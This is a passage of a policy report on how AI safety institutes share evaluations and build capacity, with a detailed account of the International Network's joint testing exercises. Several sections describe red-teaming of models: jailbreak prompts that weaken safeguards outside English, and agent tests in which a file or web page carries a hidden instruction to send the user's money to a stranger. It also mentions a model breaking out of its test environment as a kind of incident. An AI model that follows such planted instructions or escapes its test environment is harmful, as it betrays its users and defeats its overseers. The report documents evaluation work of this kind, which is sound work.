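# Capacity-building and sequencing in international cooperation on AI safety

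## What is AI safety cooperation between governments, and who takes part?

AI safety cooperation between governments is the exchange of knowledge, tools and test results among public bodies that study the dangers of advanced AI systems. Britain and the United States announced the first such bodies only in November 2023, and the International Network, a group with ten members, has met since November 2024. Most of the cooperation is voluntary, so each government decides what to share and when to stop. It is unclear whether the exchange helps anyone besides the few agencies that already know how to test AI models, and whether a state should build its own expertise before or after it joins international arrangements.

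An AI safety institute is a government body, or one with a government mandate, that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, divides this work into research on how models behave, testing of models before companies release them, and guidance for industry and the public. Governments rarely give one office all three jobs. According to the paper, they did so here because the technology was moving so fast, and so many questions in safety research were still open, that they needed in-house capacity for each.

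Few of these bodies can forbid anything. The head of the Korean institute, in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026), calls it a "sherpa" and not a regulator. The EU's AI Office is the main exception, since it writes codes of practice for developers under the AI Act. Several institutes have dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The US government turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) still describes it as the federal body responsible for evaluating the most advanced models. "Safety institute" remains a convenient label for all of them.

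### What it takes to test a model

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The evaluations discussed in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) are mainly tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons.

An institute might want to know whether a new model could help an amateur break into a company's computers. Its staff first write down the exact question and choose relevant tasks, perhaps breaking into practice networks with known weaknesses. They fix the model's settings and the rules for scoring its attempts. They then try to get the best performance the model is capable of, which is called elicitation, by rewording instructions, adjusting settings and giving the model software tools. They run the tasks, keep logs, and look for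 faults in the test itself. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the Network's first guide to good practice, which sets out roughly this procedure.

Testing needs specialists because a low score can mean either that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to elicit it. Telling the two apart requires someone who knows how such models work and someone, often a different person, who knows enough about hacking or virology to recognise a near miss. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) reports that the Network's members agree evaluators should check their results, for instance by reading transcripts of what the model did, even when money and staff are short.

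Computing is the next expense. A model can give different answers to the same question, so a single run is weak evidence, and long tasks use a lot of processing time. The French institute has published advice for evaluators who are short of time, computing, expertise or access.

Leading companies keep their most capable models on their own servers, so an institute needs the developer's permission to test them before release. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US institute examine their models before and after release, but Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements are not legally binding. After release, an institute can test a model as any customer might, though with the developer's safeguards switched on. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and an institute can test those without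 the developer's consent if it has the computers to run them.

An agency's technical capacity consists of its staff, skills, computing, data and access to models. Access to models is the only one of these that a government cannot simply buy or train.

### Four kinds of exchange

Governments exchange testing tools, test results, information about risks and incidents and, in a loose sense, access to models. These place very different demands on the receiver, which the common label "information sharing" hides.

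A warning about a risk or an incident is the simplest information to use. It might report that criminals have found a way round a model's safeguards, or that a model has broken out of its test environment. The receiver needs a secure channel and an official who answers it, some idea of where the model is in use at home, and technicians with the authority to act, but it need not be able to test the model itself. Canada's 2026 agreement with Korea covers information on risks, as does its similar agreement with Australia. In October 2026 about 400 scientists went much further, calling for an international body that would keep a registry of serious security incidents (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). Common definitions of an incident would help any such system, and Adan and colleagues list them among the things institutes can share at very low risk.

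Testing tools are software, sets of test questions and templates for reports. Adan and colleagues put evaluation software in the low-risk group too, and UK AISI has released an engineering handbook for evaluators. To use a tool, the receiver needs engineers, computing power and a model to test. It will often have to adapt the material as well, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language. Institutes learn some of this in joint testing exercises, in which several of them evaluate the same models to compare methods and results. Kenya took part in one on languages, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). But Adan and colleagues say institutes may prefer to keep better elicitation techniques to themselves, because rivals could use them to build stronger systems. So a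 new agency may well receive the software without the skills it needs to get meaningful scores.

In 2024, Anthropic let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and the institute passed its findings to its American counterpart, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. When an agency uses another's findings to reach its own decision, and stays responsible for that decision, it practises reliance, a term from medicines regulation. The agency needs to know which version of the model the testers examined, under what settings, and how hard they tried to draw out its capabilities. It must also be able to judge whether the findings hold in its own country.

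Agencies with little capacity could in principle gain the most from shared results. Adan and colleagues argue that if institutes pass on what they find, all of them can be well informed even though only some have access to models. But developers may be less willing to let an institute test their models if they expect it to share the results, they note, and governments guard findings that touch on national security. They suggest sharing methods of testing national security risks within a group of institutes whose countries already share intelligence. The Canadian institute favours openness about an evaluation's purpose and method, but would withhold sensitive material such as datasets on weapons or cyberattacks and ways of defeating a model's safeguards. Most institutes will probably receive only the harmless results.

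Access to models differs from the other things governments exchange because governments do not own the models, and the developer decides whether to grant access. A government can only help or hinder. The receiving government needs an agreement with the company, premises secure enough to satisfy the company, and staff able to use the access. It may also need the goodwill of the developer's home government. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain until American authorities judged them secure. The administration reversed the policy in October, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, which cites the *Telegraph*.

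NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes UK AISI as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates AI models, and reports that Anthropic had not given the agency the latest version of its Mythos model. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said after the reversal that a country dependent on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". If Britain's access is this fragile, a smaller institute with less to offer developers is unlikely to get more reliable access.

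### The International Network

Much of the exchange still happens through agreements between two countries. The main forum for larger groups is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which grew out of a statement of intent from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Germany and Italy signed that statement and looked like potential members, but in September the US government announced that Kenya would take the last place, and the two European countries take part only through the EU. The network launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten members. Four were from Asia and the Pacific (Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia), three from Europe (Britain, France and the European Commission), two from North America (the United States and Canada) and one from Africa (Kenya). Kenya was the only member from outside the rich world. Counting every EU country, the ten members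 cover 35 of the 193 UN member states.

France, Kenya and Australia joined as founding members before their institutes existed, or at least before they were fully set up. The Australian government planned to open its institute in the first half of 2026, more than a year after the launch. Just before the San Francisco meeting, CSIS took the three countries' presence as a sign that more institutes were on the way.

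The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) lists four areas of work for the network's members. Three of them, research, testing and guidance, match the functions of an institute, and the fourth is inclusion. The members said they would engage countries "at all levels of development" by sharing information and technical tools, and hoped this would increase the capacity of a wider range of actors to take part in the science of AI safety. This promise is to outsiders as much as to members, but it is soft, because it is qualified by the words "where appropriate" and the statement contains no budget, target or date.

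The Network also had little organisation to carry it out. Adan and colleagues observed in 2024 that it had no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions, and saw it as more a gathering than an entity. They proposed two tiers of membership. Countries with established institutes would be core members, with votes and full access to shared resources, while countries at an early stage would be associates with partial access. They also suggested joint funding for members that lack resources. The scheme would let more states join, but it would give less access to the associates, who have the most to learn.

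In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members changed the name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became Network Coordinator and holds the role for 2026. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* uses that title and does not mention a chair. The announcement covered measurement and evaluation but did not include the pledge of inclusion. The members' list of agreed practices from February 2026 partly reflects that pledge, as it includes testing across languages and cultures. When the network met again in Seoul in July 2026, it had the same ten members as at the start.

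United Nations bodies, by contrast, start from the principle that every state belongs. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two of them by consensus. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly assessment of the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for all member states, with its first full session in Geneva in July 2026. Neither can regulate, according to the UN's *FAQ*, and the Panel synthesises existing research instead of testing models. A state with no AI specialists gets the Panel's report on the same day as the United States, but not the working contact between testers that the Network offers its members. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, wants to link the UN bodies with the Network so that a wider group of countries has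 a say in what the institutes measure.

### Who benefits, and what should come first?

Calls for firmer cooperation grew in the second half of 2026. In September, twenty countries, including South Africa and Turkey, asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* that on the same day President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejects any such scheme. An institution like this would be a multilateral arrangement, meaning a standing agreement or body of many states with shared rules, duties or procedures, whether or not these are legally binding.

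In the more modest Paris Call of 9 November 2026, governments and companies undertook to build on the Network's work, publish non-sensitive test results in a common public repository, and strengthen early warning of serious incidents. They will also study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The repository could matter to states outside the Network because they could read it without joining. But the text is non-binding, a weakness that critics stress in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed it. Sierra Leone attended the meeting but is not among the signatories listed in BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

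One of three open questions about this cooperation is who benefits from it. The same document may be very useful to an agency with several years of its own tests or cases, but of little use to one that opened recently or has few specialists, because people rely on what they already know to understand new knowledge. Economists call this ability absorptive capacity. Yet the less experienced agency also has more to learn, and may receive results it could never have produced itself.

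Another question is whether developing states gain, either from the exchange itself or from capacity-building, which is outside help meant to raise a state's technical capacity. The term "developing states" covers countries in very different positions. India, which hosted the AI Impact Summit in 2026, and Brazil both have large pools of engineers, though neither belongs to the Network. Other developing states have no AI strategy at all, and a foreign institute with a warning to pass on might struggle to find the right office to call. What helps India may be useless to those states, and Kenya's experience inside the Network is only one case.

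The last question concerns sequencing, the order in which a state builds domestic capacity and makes international commitments. If a government waits until it has expertise, others may have already written the rules. A government that signs first may take on duties it cannot carry out, or it may gain the training and money it lacked through membership.

Governments have only about three years of experience cooperating on AI safety, so most of the usable evidence on capacity-building and sequencing comes from other fields. Regulators of competition, securities, tax and medicines have exchanged information or one another's assessments for much longer. Under treaties on health, trade, the environment and nuclear safety, countries have built capacity and taken on obligations in several different orders. These fields are imperfect guides to AI safety. For example, a tax office can compel a company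 to hand over its records, but most AI safety institutes have to ask for the model they want to test.

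## Why might shared information be worth more to an experienced agency?

When governments share information about AI, experienced agencies understand more of what they receive, can more easily bear the cost of taking part, have more to offer in return, and are more likely to have the security that other governments look for. But a new agency will already know less of the material. Which agency gains more depends largely on whether the sender shares raw material or a conclusion the receiver can act on.

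### Absorptive capacity

*Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990), the best-known account of the concept, defines it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. Part of the paper's evidence that this ability depends on prior knowledge comes from psychology. In one experiment it cites, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, Lisp, much more effectively than students who started with Lisp, partly because they better understood the programming concepts.

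An institute that receives the logs of another institute's hacking test has the same trouble interpreting a low score as the original testers had. If the model found the weakness each time but then failed because a tool was badly configured, an experienced reader might notice, while a newcomer would see only that the model failed.

An agency needs more than one expert on its staff to make good use of outside information. Organisations often rely on a few "gatekeepers", who follow outside work and translate it for their colleagues, but Cohen and Levinthal point out that the colleagues need some background too. Gatekeepers are also less effective when a field changes quickly, because nobody knows in advance who in the organisation will need a given piece of news. A firm can't simply buy the ability by hiring people or consultants, because much of what new technical staff need to know is specific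 to the organisation, and they take a long time to become useful. An engineer who joins a government institute from an AI company knows how to run a test, but still has to learn which ministry can act on a bad result and what evidence its lawyers will want.

Cohen and Levinthal also describe what they call lockout. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field finds it more expensive to catch up each year, because new knowledge builds on old. It may not notice that it should catch up, since recognizing an important development takes some expertise. Similarly, officials in a government with no AI testers would be the least likely to see why they should hire some. Lockout is plausible, but the paper's data do not test it.

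Cohen and Levinthal used data on research spending by 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturing firms from 1975 to 1977. They reasoned that if firms do research partly to learn from others, they should spend more of their revenue on it where outside knowledge is harder to absorb. Basic science is harder to absorb than applied science because basic scientists do not write with a particular firm's problems in mind. As predicted, research spending rose more with the relevance of basic science to an industry than with the relevance of applied science. Computer science was an exception. Although it is an applied field, its effect resembled that of the basic sciences, and Cohen and Levinthal suggest that its rapid progress may be why.

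This evidence is indirect. It suggests that firms behave as if they need their own expertise to learn, but it does not compare what expert and inexpert firms gain from the same information.

The theory also allows for cases in which expertise matters very little. Outside knowledge takes more expertise to use when it is complex, not clearly written down, produced for another purpose, or part of a fast-moving field. But Cohen and Levinthal say a firm's own research makes no difference if anyone can use the knowledge without training. They expect an innovation built into a machine to spread faster than one that relies on the buyer's skill. In AI safety, drawing out a model's full abilities takes a lot of expertise, whereas hospitals need almost none to follow a notice telling them to switch off a particular feature.

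Unlike firms, government agencies have no commercial ends and don't lose customers to competitors if they learn slowly, which might matter here. Researchers in public administration have still applied the concept of absorptive capacity to them. Butler and Ferlie (2019), in *Developing Absorptive Capacity Theory for Public Service Organizations*, worked with an English police force and a local education partnership as they created and adopted a tool for mapping working relationships in project teams. The ability to use new knowledge grew gradually, and it depended on project managers who knew the organisation well enough to change the routines that got in the way. Butler and Ferlie also cite a finding by Harvey and colleagues that British public agencies often respond badly to published information about their own poor performance, so having the information was evidently not enough.

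The evidence comes from two agencies and a management tool, which is weak support for a claim about institutes that exchange test results. The concept is also vague. More than 10,000 publications cite it, but Butler and Ferlie report complaints that its basis is still unclear. The basic mechanism probably carries over to agencies, because it depends on how people learn rather than on the profit motive, but the size of the effect in a government institute is unknown.

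### Cost, reciprocity and trust

Cooperation takes staff time, and most of the work does not shrink with the size of the agency. Someone has to attend the meetings, comment on the drafts and keep the secure channel working. If this occupies one specialist full-time, an institute with a hundred specialists gives up 1% of its workforce, while an institute with ten gives up 10%. The burden grows with the number of forums. CSIS notes that the G7, the OECD, the UN and several other bodies all make demands on a small community of officials who know something about AI safety. Participants also have to do more than attend. Cohen and Levinthal warn firms that join research ventures in fast-moving fields that they must also invest internally if they want to use the results.

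Sharing also saves money because institutes can avoid repeating one another's research, which CSIS counts among the main reasons for having the International Network. But an institute saves money this way only if it would otherwise have done the research. One that could never have afforded the research may still gain from the result.

Experienced agencies also benefit from reciprocity. When cooperation is voluntary, an institute can choose whom to help, and it has good reason to favour partners that can share their own results or find mistakes in its methods. Vantaggiato's *Drivers of regulatory networking* finds that European energy regulators with more money and staff seek out colleagues abroad more actively and are sought out more often themselves. This is some evidence of reciprocity, but not proof, because larger regulators also have more staff to respond to enquiries.

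A new agency may also have local knowledge to trade. Kerber and Wendel (2016), in *Regulatory Networks, Legal Federalism, and Multi-level Regulatory Systems*, argue that national regulators know their own markets better than any central body can, and that they learn from one another partly because they try different things. Kenya's institute could tell British testers whether a safeguard works in Swahili, or how local fraudsters use a chatbot. This knowledge is valuable only if the British testers want it, and an institute that worries mainly about biological weapons may not do much to earn it.

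Trust matters because the same information can help both defenders and attackers. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) describes a tension between sharing safety advances and limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities, because the two are often hard to separate. For example, a report on how testers got past a model's safeguards also shows attackers how to do it. Before sending such a report, an institute will want to know whether the receiver has secure computers and vetted staff, and whether the receiver's own government might misuse the contents. A leak could also lead the developer to stop cooperating with the sender.

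New agencies are at a disadvantage here because they have no record of keeping secrets. Regular contact can build trust between regulators, according to the research that Kerber and Wendel review, but a newcomer needs some trust to get that contact. Trust also differs from competence, so a skilled institute in a rival state may be refused a document that a much weaker institute in an allied one receives.

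### Why a new agency might gain more

An experienced agency may already know much of what others could tell it, which would make shared information less valuable to it. *Optimal Cognitive Distance and Absorptive Capacity* (2007), a study of alliances between technology firms, found that a firm's own past research helped it absorb its partners' knowledge but also made it harder to find anything new. The study also tested how a firm's innovation varies with the difference between its knowledge and its partner's. Innovation first rises with this difference, because the partners have more to teach each other, and then falls, because they have too little in common to understand each other. A 2005 conference version of the work drew on 994 alliances formed or active between 1986 and 1996.

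If agencies behave like these firms, a new institute might learn more from one that opened two years earlier than from the most advanced institute. An advanced institute would need unusual partners to learn much, so it would have a selfish reason to work with countries unlike its own.

A finished finding can be worth more to a new institute than to an experienced one. Suppose one institute finds that a model connected to email will forward private messages to a stranger who asks in the right way, and that switching off one setting prevents it. An experienced institute, which could have found the problem itself, saves a few weeks of work. A new institute gets something it would never have had, provided it trusts the source and has someone who can get government offices to change the setting.

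Research on regulators also offers some support for this. Vantaggiato (2019), in *Networking for resources*, finds that European energy regulators with fewer staff use their networks to compensate, and suggests that cooperation improves national regulation beyond what domestic resources would allow. But her other work finds that richer regulators network more actively, which contradicts the idea that poorer ones make up for their lack of resources by seeking more contacts. The two findings might be compatible, because a small regulator could have few contacts and still gain a lot from each.

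### AI safety as a public good

Sometimes the agency's skills do not matter. Suppose British testers find a way to make a popular model explain how to sabotage a water plant. They tell the developer, which repairs the model on its own servers, so users in Nairobi get the same repaired model as users in Manchester. Kenya would be safer even if it had no institute and nobody in its government read the British report.

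Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can be kept from enjoying it, as with a stable climate. Blomquist and colleagues argue that AI safety is largely a public good, since protective measures tend to benefit people far beyond the country that paid for them. A population can therefore gain from cooperation even if its agency learns nothing.

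The protection has gaps, however. The testers can only report the defect, and the developer has to fix it. Copies that people have already downloaded keep the defect until somebody replaces them. Testers also find only what they look for, so a defect that appears in Amharic may go unnoticed through years of careful testing in English.

The resources used to produce safety are also much less of a public good than safety itself. Specialists and computers are scarce, and an institute that hires a good tester leaves one fewer for everyone else. Knowledge can be copied freely, but its owner can keep it secret. Blomquist and colleagues use the standard term "club good" for things, such as satellite networks, that many can share without loss but that outsiders can be kept from using. Unpublished test results shared among a few institutes fit that description well.

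If a country enjoys the protection without paying for it, its government has less reason to fund an institute. This is the free-rider problem, and if enough governments reason this way, the world will do too little testing. Blomquist and colleagues point out that a few states may have enough resources and enough at stake to supply a public good whatever others do. Britain and the United States would presumably test models for their own security even if nobody joined them. A poor state can therefore get some protection for free, but it has no say over which dangers the testers look for or whether they keep testing.

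### A worked example

A simple formula shows how these effects can pull in different directions:

Net benefit = n × a × v − c

Here v is the value of a piece of information to an agency that did not have it and could use all of it. The share that is new to the agency is n, the share it can use is a, and c is the cost of taking part. Multiplying novelty by usability makes sense because information has no value to an agency that already has it or cannot use it. *Empirical tests of optimal cognitive distance* also treats the value of learning as a product with novelty as one factor.

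The figures in the table are invented. For both agencies, v is 100 and c is 10. The experienced agency already knows most of what it receives, so its n is 0.3, compared with 0.9 for the new agency.

| What arrives | Agency | n | a | n × a × v | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw test logs | Experienced | 0.3 | 0.8 | 24 | 14 |
| Raw test logs | New | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18 | 8 |
| Finished warning with instructions | Experienced | 0.3 | 0.9 | 27 | 17 |
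| Finished warning with instructions | New | 0.9 | 0.7 | 63 | 53 |

The experienced agency gains more from the logs, and the new agency gains about three times as much from the warning. Only a, the share of the information an agency can use, differs between the two forms. Writing up the logs as a warning barely raises a for the experienced agency, whose staff could have worked out most of the warning themselves, but more than triples it for the new agency.

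If the new agency could use 27 percent of the logs instead of 20, it would gain more from them than the experienced one, so even a short training course might reverse the ranking. Both agencies face the same cost in this example, so the cost doesn't affect which gains more, but it can determine whether taking part is worthwhile. At a cost of 20, the experienced agency would still gain 4 from the logs, while the new agency would lose 2. In practice, a small agency probably bears the heavier cost, for the reasons given above.

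The table's figures also depend on both agencies receiving every warning, which is doubtful because sharing depends on reciprocity and trust. If other institutes send the new agency only one warning in four but it still pays the full cost of membership, its average net benefit falls from 53 to about 6, well below the experienced agency's 17. With these figures, the new agency needs to receive at least 43 percent of the warnings to benefit as much as the experienced agency.

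Looking at a single exchange leaves out what the agencies learn for next time. Cohen and Levinthal stress that learning takes effort, and they cite a study of programming students whose success in writing new programs depended on how well they understood why the examples worked. An agency that struggles through raw logs may find the next set easier, so its a rises. One that only follows instructions may be no more capable after a hundred warnings than after the first. Finished warnings could therefore be the best thing to send a new agency this year but a poor way to build its expertise over ten years. Sending the warning with the logs behind it, and someone to explain them, might help the agency now and build its expertise, but would take more work from the sender.

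### What the evidence should show

If the form of the information matters as much as the example suggests, experienced agencies should benefit most from joint investigations and exchanges of method, while states with few specialists should benefit most from completed work, such as another regulator's assessment of a medicine. The example would be misleading if experienced agencies gained more even from completed work. This could happen if only they had the legal powers to act on it, in which case v would also differ between agencies.

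If fixed costs are important, we should see small agencies join networks but rarely attend or contribute, and do more when someone else pays. If reciprocity is important, information in voluntary networks should circulate mainly among the strongest members, and a duty to share with everyone should narrow the gap between them and the rest. If trust is important, we should see even states with capable officials wait for sensitive data until they can show that they protect it.

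Lockout is the hardest of these ideas to test because it takes years to appear. It implies that states that start late fall further behind, even when others share information freely. If states that first relied on foreign assessments later produced good ones of their own, the danger would look much smaller, and a government could rely on other countries' expertise first and build its own later.

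## Who has gained from the exchange of AI evaluations so far?

The clearest documented gains have gone to institutes that ran the models themselves. The International Network had published three joint testing exercises by October 2026. Kenya contributed to at least two of them, but there is no record that it ran a model in any. This does not prove that Kenya gained little, because the institutes have published who did what but very little about what each was newly able to do afterwards.

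### The pilot of November 2024

In October and November 2024, testers from the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran three public tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download, and met weekly to compare results. The tests covered school mathematics, reading questions that sometimes had no answer in the text, and the model's abilities in fourteen languages. The testers suspected that the first two were too easy to reveal anything new, but used them because, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) explained, the aim was to learn how to test together.

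On the mathematics problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Yet Singapore's team scored it at 89.9 percent, Britain's at 94.8 and the United States' at 96.4. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes for the gap. Their software picked the final answer out of the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on how much the model could write. After the teams fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

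This is the best evidence that any institute has gained from joint testing. Six points on a school maths test hardly matter, but the same fault in a test of hacking skills could make a dangerous model look safe. Singapore's team learned of the problem because it had run the test itself and could follow the other teams' code. The seven members that gave only general input had no scores of their own to correct, though they could read about the lesson afterwards.

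The reading test showed how much a score depends on the tester's effort. The Americans wrote detailed instructions for the model, spent extra time improving them, and got 82.7 out of 100. Singapore and Britain used basic instructions and got 77.5 and 73.3. Nobody had made a mistake, so the members discussed how to document such choices and whether to settle methods before a test begins.

The American institute ran the language test alone. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, but the worked examples were always in English, which may have widened the gap. The members thought native speakers could make later tests fairer.

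### Ten languages, February 2025

Singapore and Japan led the main part of the second exercise, which examined whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. The models tested were Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, both free to download. The members prepared more than 6,000 translated prompts in Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

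Singapore's staff ran the tests for all ten languages on their own software platform, Moonshot, and wrote the guide for marking the answers. A third model and people who spoke the language both marked each answer. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on their own systems. Canada, France, Kenya and South Korea marked answers in their languages and wrote up their findings.

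*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English. Human markers accepted 85.1 percent of one model's answers on average and 73.7 percent of the other's. Jailbreaks were the main weakness. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. The two models also differed in safety by up to 31 percentage points in Kiswahili. Each reported result comes from a single run, and most languages had few markers, so small differences between languages mean little.

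People caught errors that the automatic marker missed. Its marks differed from theirs on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9 percent in Japanese. In one French test, a model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It replied that it could not reveal the password but that it was not "Delta012", which the automatic marker counted as a success. Canada's markers also found a faulty prompt about *The Waste Land*. It was meant to test for copyright abuse, but T.S. Eliot's works have been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

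Britain led a smaller part of the testing, on cybersecurity. Its testers ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking tasks, and on a French test with 13,000 prompts. Members in several countries then read the test logs with Inspect, Britain's testing software. Agreeing on software and instructions at the start made the review faster than in the pilot, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). This saved time for every member with staff who could read the logs.

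### AI agents, July 2025

The third exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The Network published the results alongside a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission. Every member except the United States took part. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the cybersecurity tests. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists Japan as a third leader, but the full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), does not.

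In Singapore's part, the agents received 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Hindi had been added, and Cantonese and Malay had been dropped. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user made an innocent request, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. The tools only simulated these actions, and a few agents noticed this. One created a fake identity as asked, then advised the user to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically".

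Seah and colleagues call the two agents Model A and Model B. Model A, which is larger and not available for download, passed about 46 percent of tasks on average across the languages. Model B, which is smaller and downloadable, passed about 23 percent. Both rates are far below those for February's chatbots, but the models and tasks had changed. An agent could also fail because it refused an innocent request or could not use its tools, so a low pass rate does not measure danger alone.

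Two more models served as automatic markers. They disagreed with human markers on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the model and the language, and most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They were usually too lenient. When an agent began a criminal task and then paused to ask for details, human markers failed the agent, but an automatic marker might pass it because the crime was incomplete. Relying on automatic marks alone would therefore have misled an institute most in languages such as Kiswahili.

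Britain's part examined how a test's settings affect its result. British, Australian and EU testers ran two downloadable models on Cybench and on an easier set of 79 hacking tasks, changing one setting at a time. The choice of tasks mattered far more than most of the settings. Attempts beyond the fifth did little to reduce uncertainty. The models gained almost nothing from a budget of more than a million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), although one of them often used up 2.5 million. A small institute could use these findings to cut its computing bill. However, both models date from 2025, and newer agents that can work for longer may make better use of a large token budget.

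### Who ran the models

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, used the reports on all three exercises to record each member's role. In every exercise, the institutes in charge also ran the main tests. The table uses the paper's records, including the number of named authors from each member in the second and third exercises, which the paper estimates from the order of names.

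| Member | Exercises led | Exercises in which it ran models | Authors, February 2025 | Authors, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Britain | 3 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 0 | Absent |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 7 | 14 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
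| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

A zero means only that nobody reported such a role, and the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. France, South Korea and the AI Office ran no models in February but did so in July. They might have learned how in the meantime, or the members might have divided the work differently, since Japan moved in the opposite direction.

Wealth does not explain the whole pattern. Canada is rich and had more than twice as many authors as Kenya in July but, like Kenya, has no record of running a model. Australia ran tests in both 2025 exercises, before its institute opened. According to the Australian government, for the February exercise the country drew on researchers from five outside bodies, including the data science arm of the national research agency, a university institute and a security firm. A country can evidently take a full part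 without an institute if it can call on experts elsewhere.

The exercise reports give no budgets or total staff numbers, so author counts are only a rough guide to what each government put in. Singapore had three times as many authors as Kenya in each exercise. Britain, whose institute is reportedly the best funded of its kind, had the same number as Kenya in February and almost three times as many in July. India is missing from the table because it is not a member of the Network. Automatic marking was among the least reliable in Telugu and Hindi, both Indian languages, yet the Network had no Indian institute to check the results.

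### Kenya's part

There is no record of what, if anything, Kenya did in the pilot. In February 2025 its staff marked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the report's section on Kiswahili. They found that some answers switched into English and others were based on a misreading of the prompt. In one case, a model gave some of the steps of an illegal act before stating that it was illegal.

In July the Kenyans wrote ten new tasks that used simulated tools and covered fraud, impersonation and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). France was the only other member outside the leadership to contribute new tasks. Kenya's staff also translated all the tasks into Kiswahili, marked the results and helped analyse the logs from the cybersecurity tests.

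This was a more important role than in February, because the Kenyans now chose some of the questions and brought regional risks into an international test. But Kenya led no part of either exercise. Singapore's team ran the Kenyan tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own criteria. Four members outside the leadership helped design the July exercise, and Kenya is the only one with no record of running a model.

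Kenya's gains are harder to establish. Its staff got marking guides, software for calculating scores, detailed results in Kiswahili and credit as authors. The February test questions are public, so anyone, including Kenya, could reuse them. Adan and colleagues found no documented right for Kenya to rerun the July evaluation or reuse its materials, and no access to the models beyond the exercise.

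Both reports name four Kenyan authors, apparently the same people. This continuity helps an institute learn, but the institute would lose a lot if one of them left. Adan and colleagues say Kenya's institute has a permanent evaluation team and a mandate lasting several years, but they found no public evidence that it has its own computers for testing.

A shortage of computing may not be the reason Kenya ran no models. The same study describes Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation that researched speech recognition with about 20 hours of processor time, paid for by an American foundation. Ten fraud tasks would not have needed a data centre either. Kenya and Singapore may have agreed to specialise, and results are easier to compare when one team runs all the tests.

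Adan and colleagues classify Kenya's role as "extractive collaboration", their term for projects in which Africans supply labour, data or some of the design while others control the framework and the computing. The label seems harsher than the evidence supports, because it describes who controlled the work and not how much the Kenyan staff learned from it. They also count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so a member that ran none could hardly have scored well.

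### Taking part and benefiting

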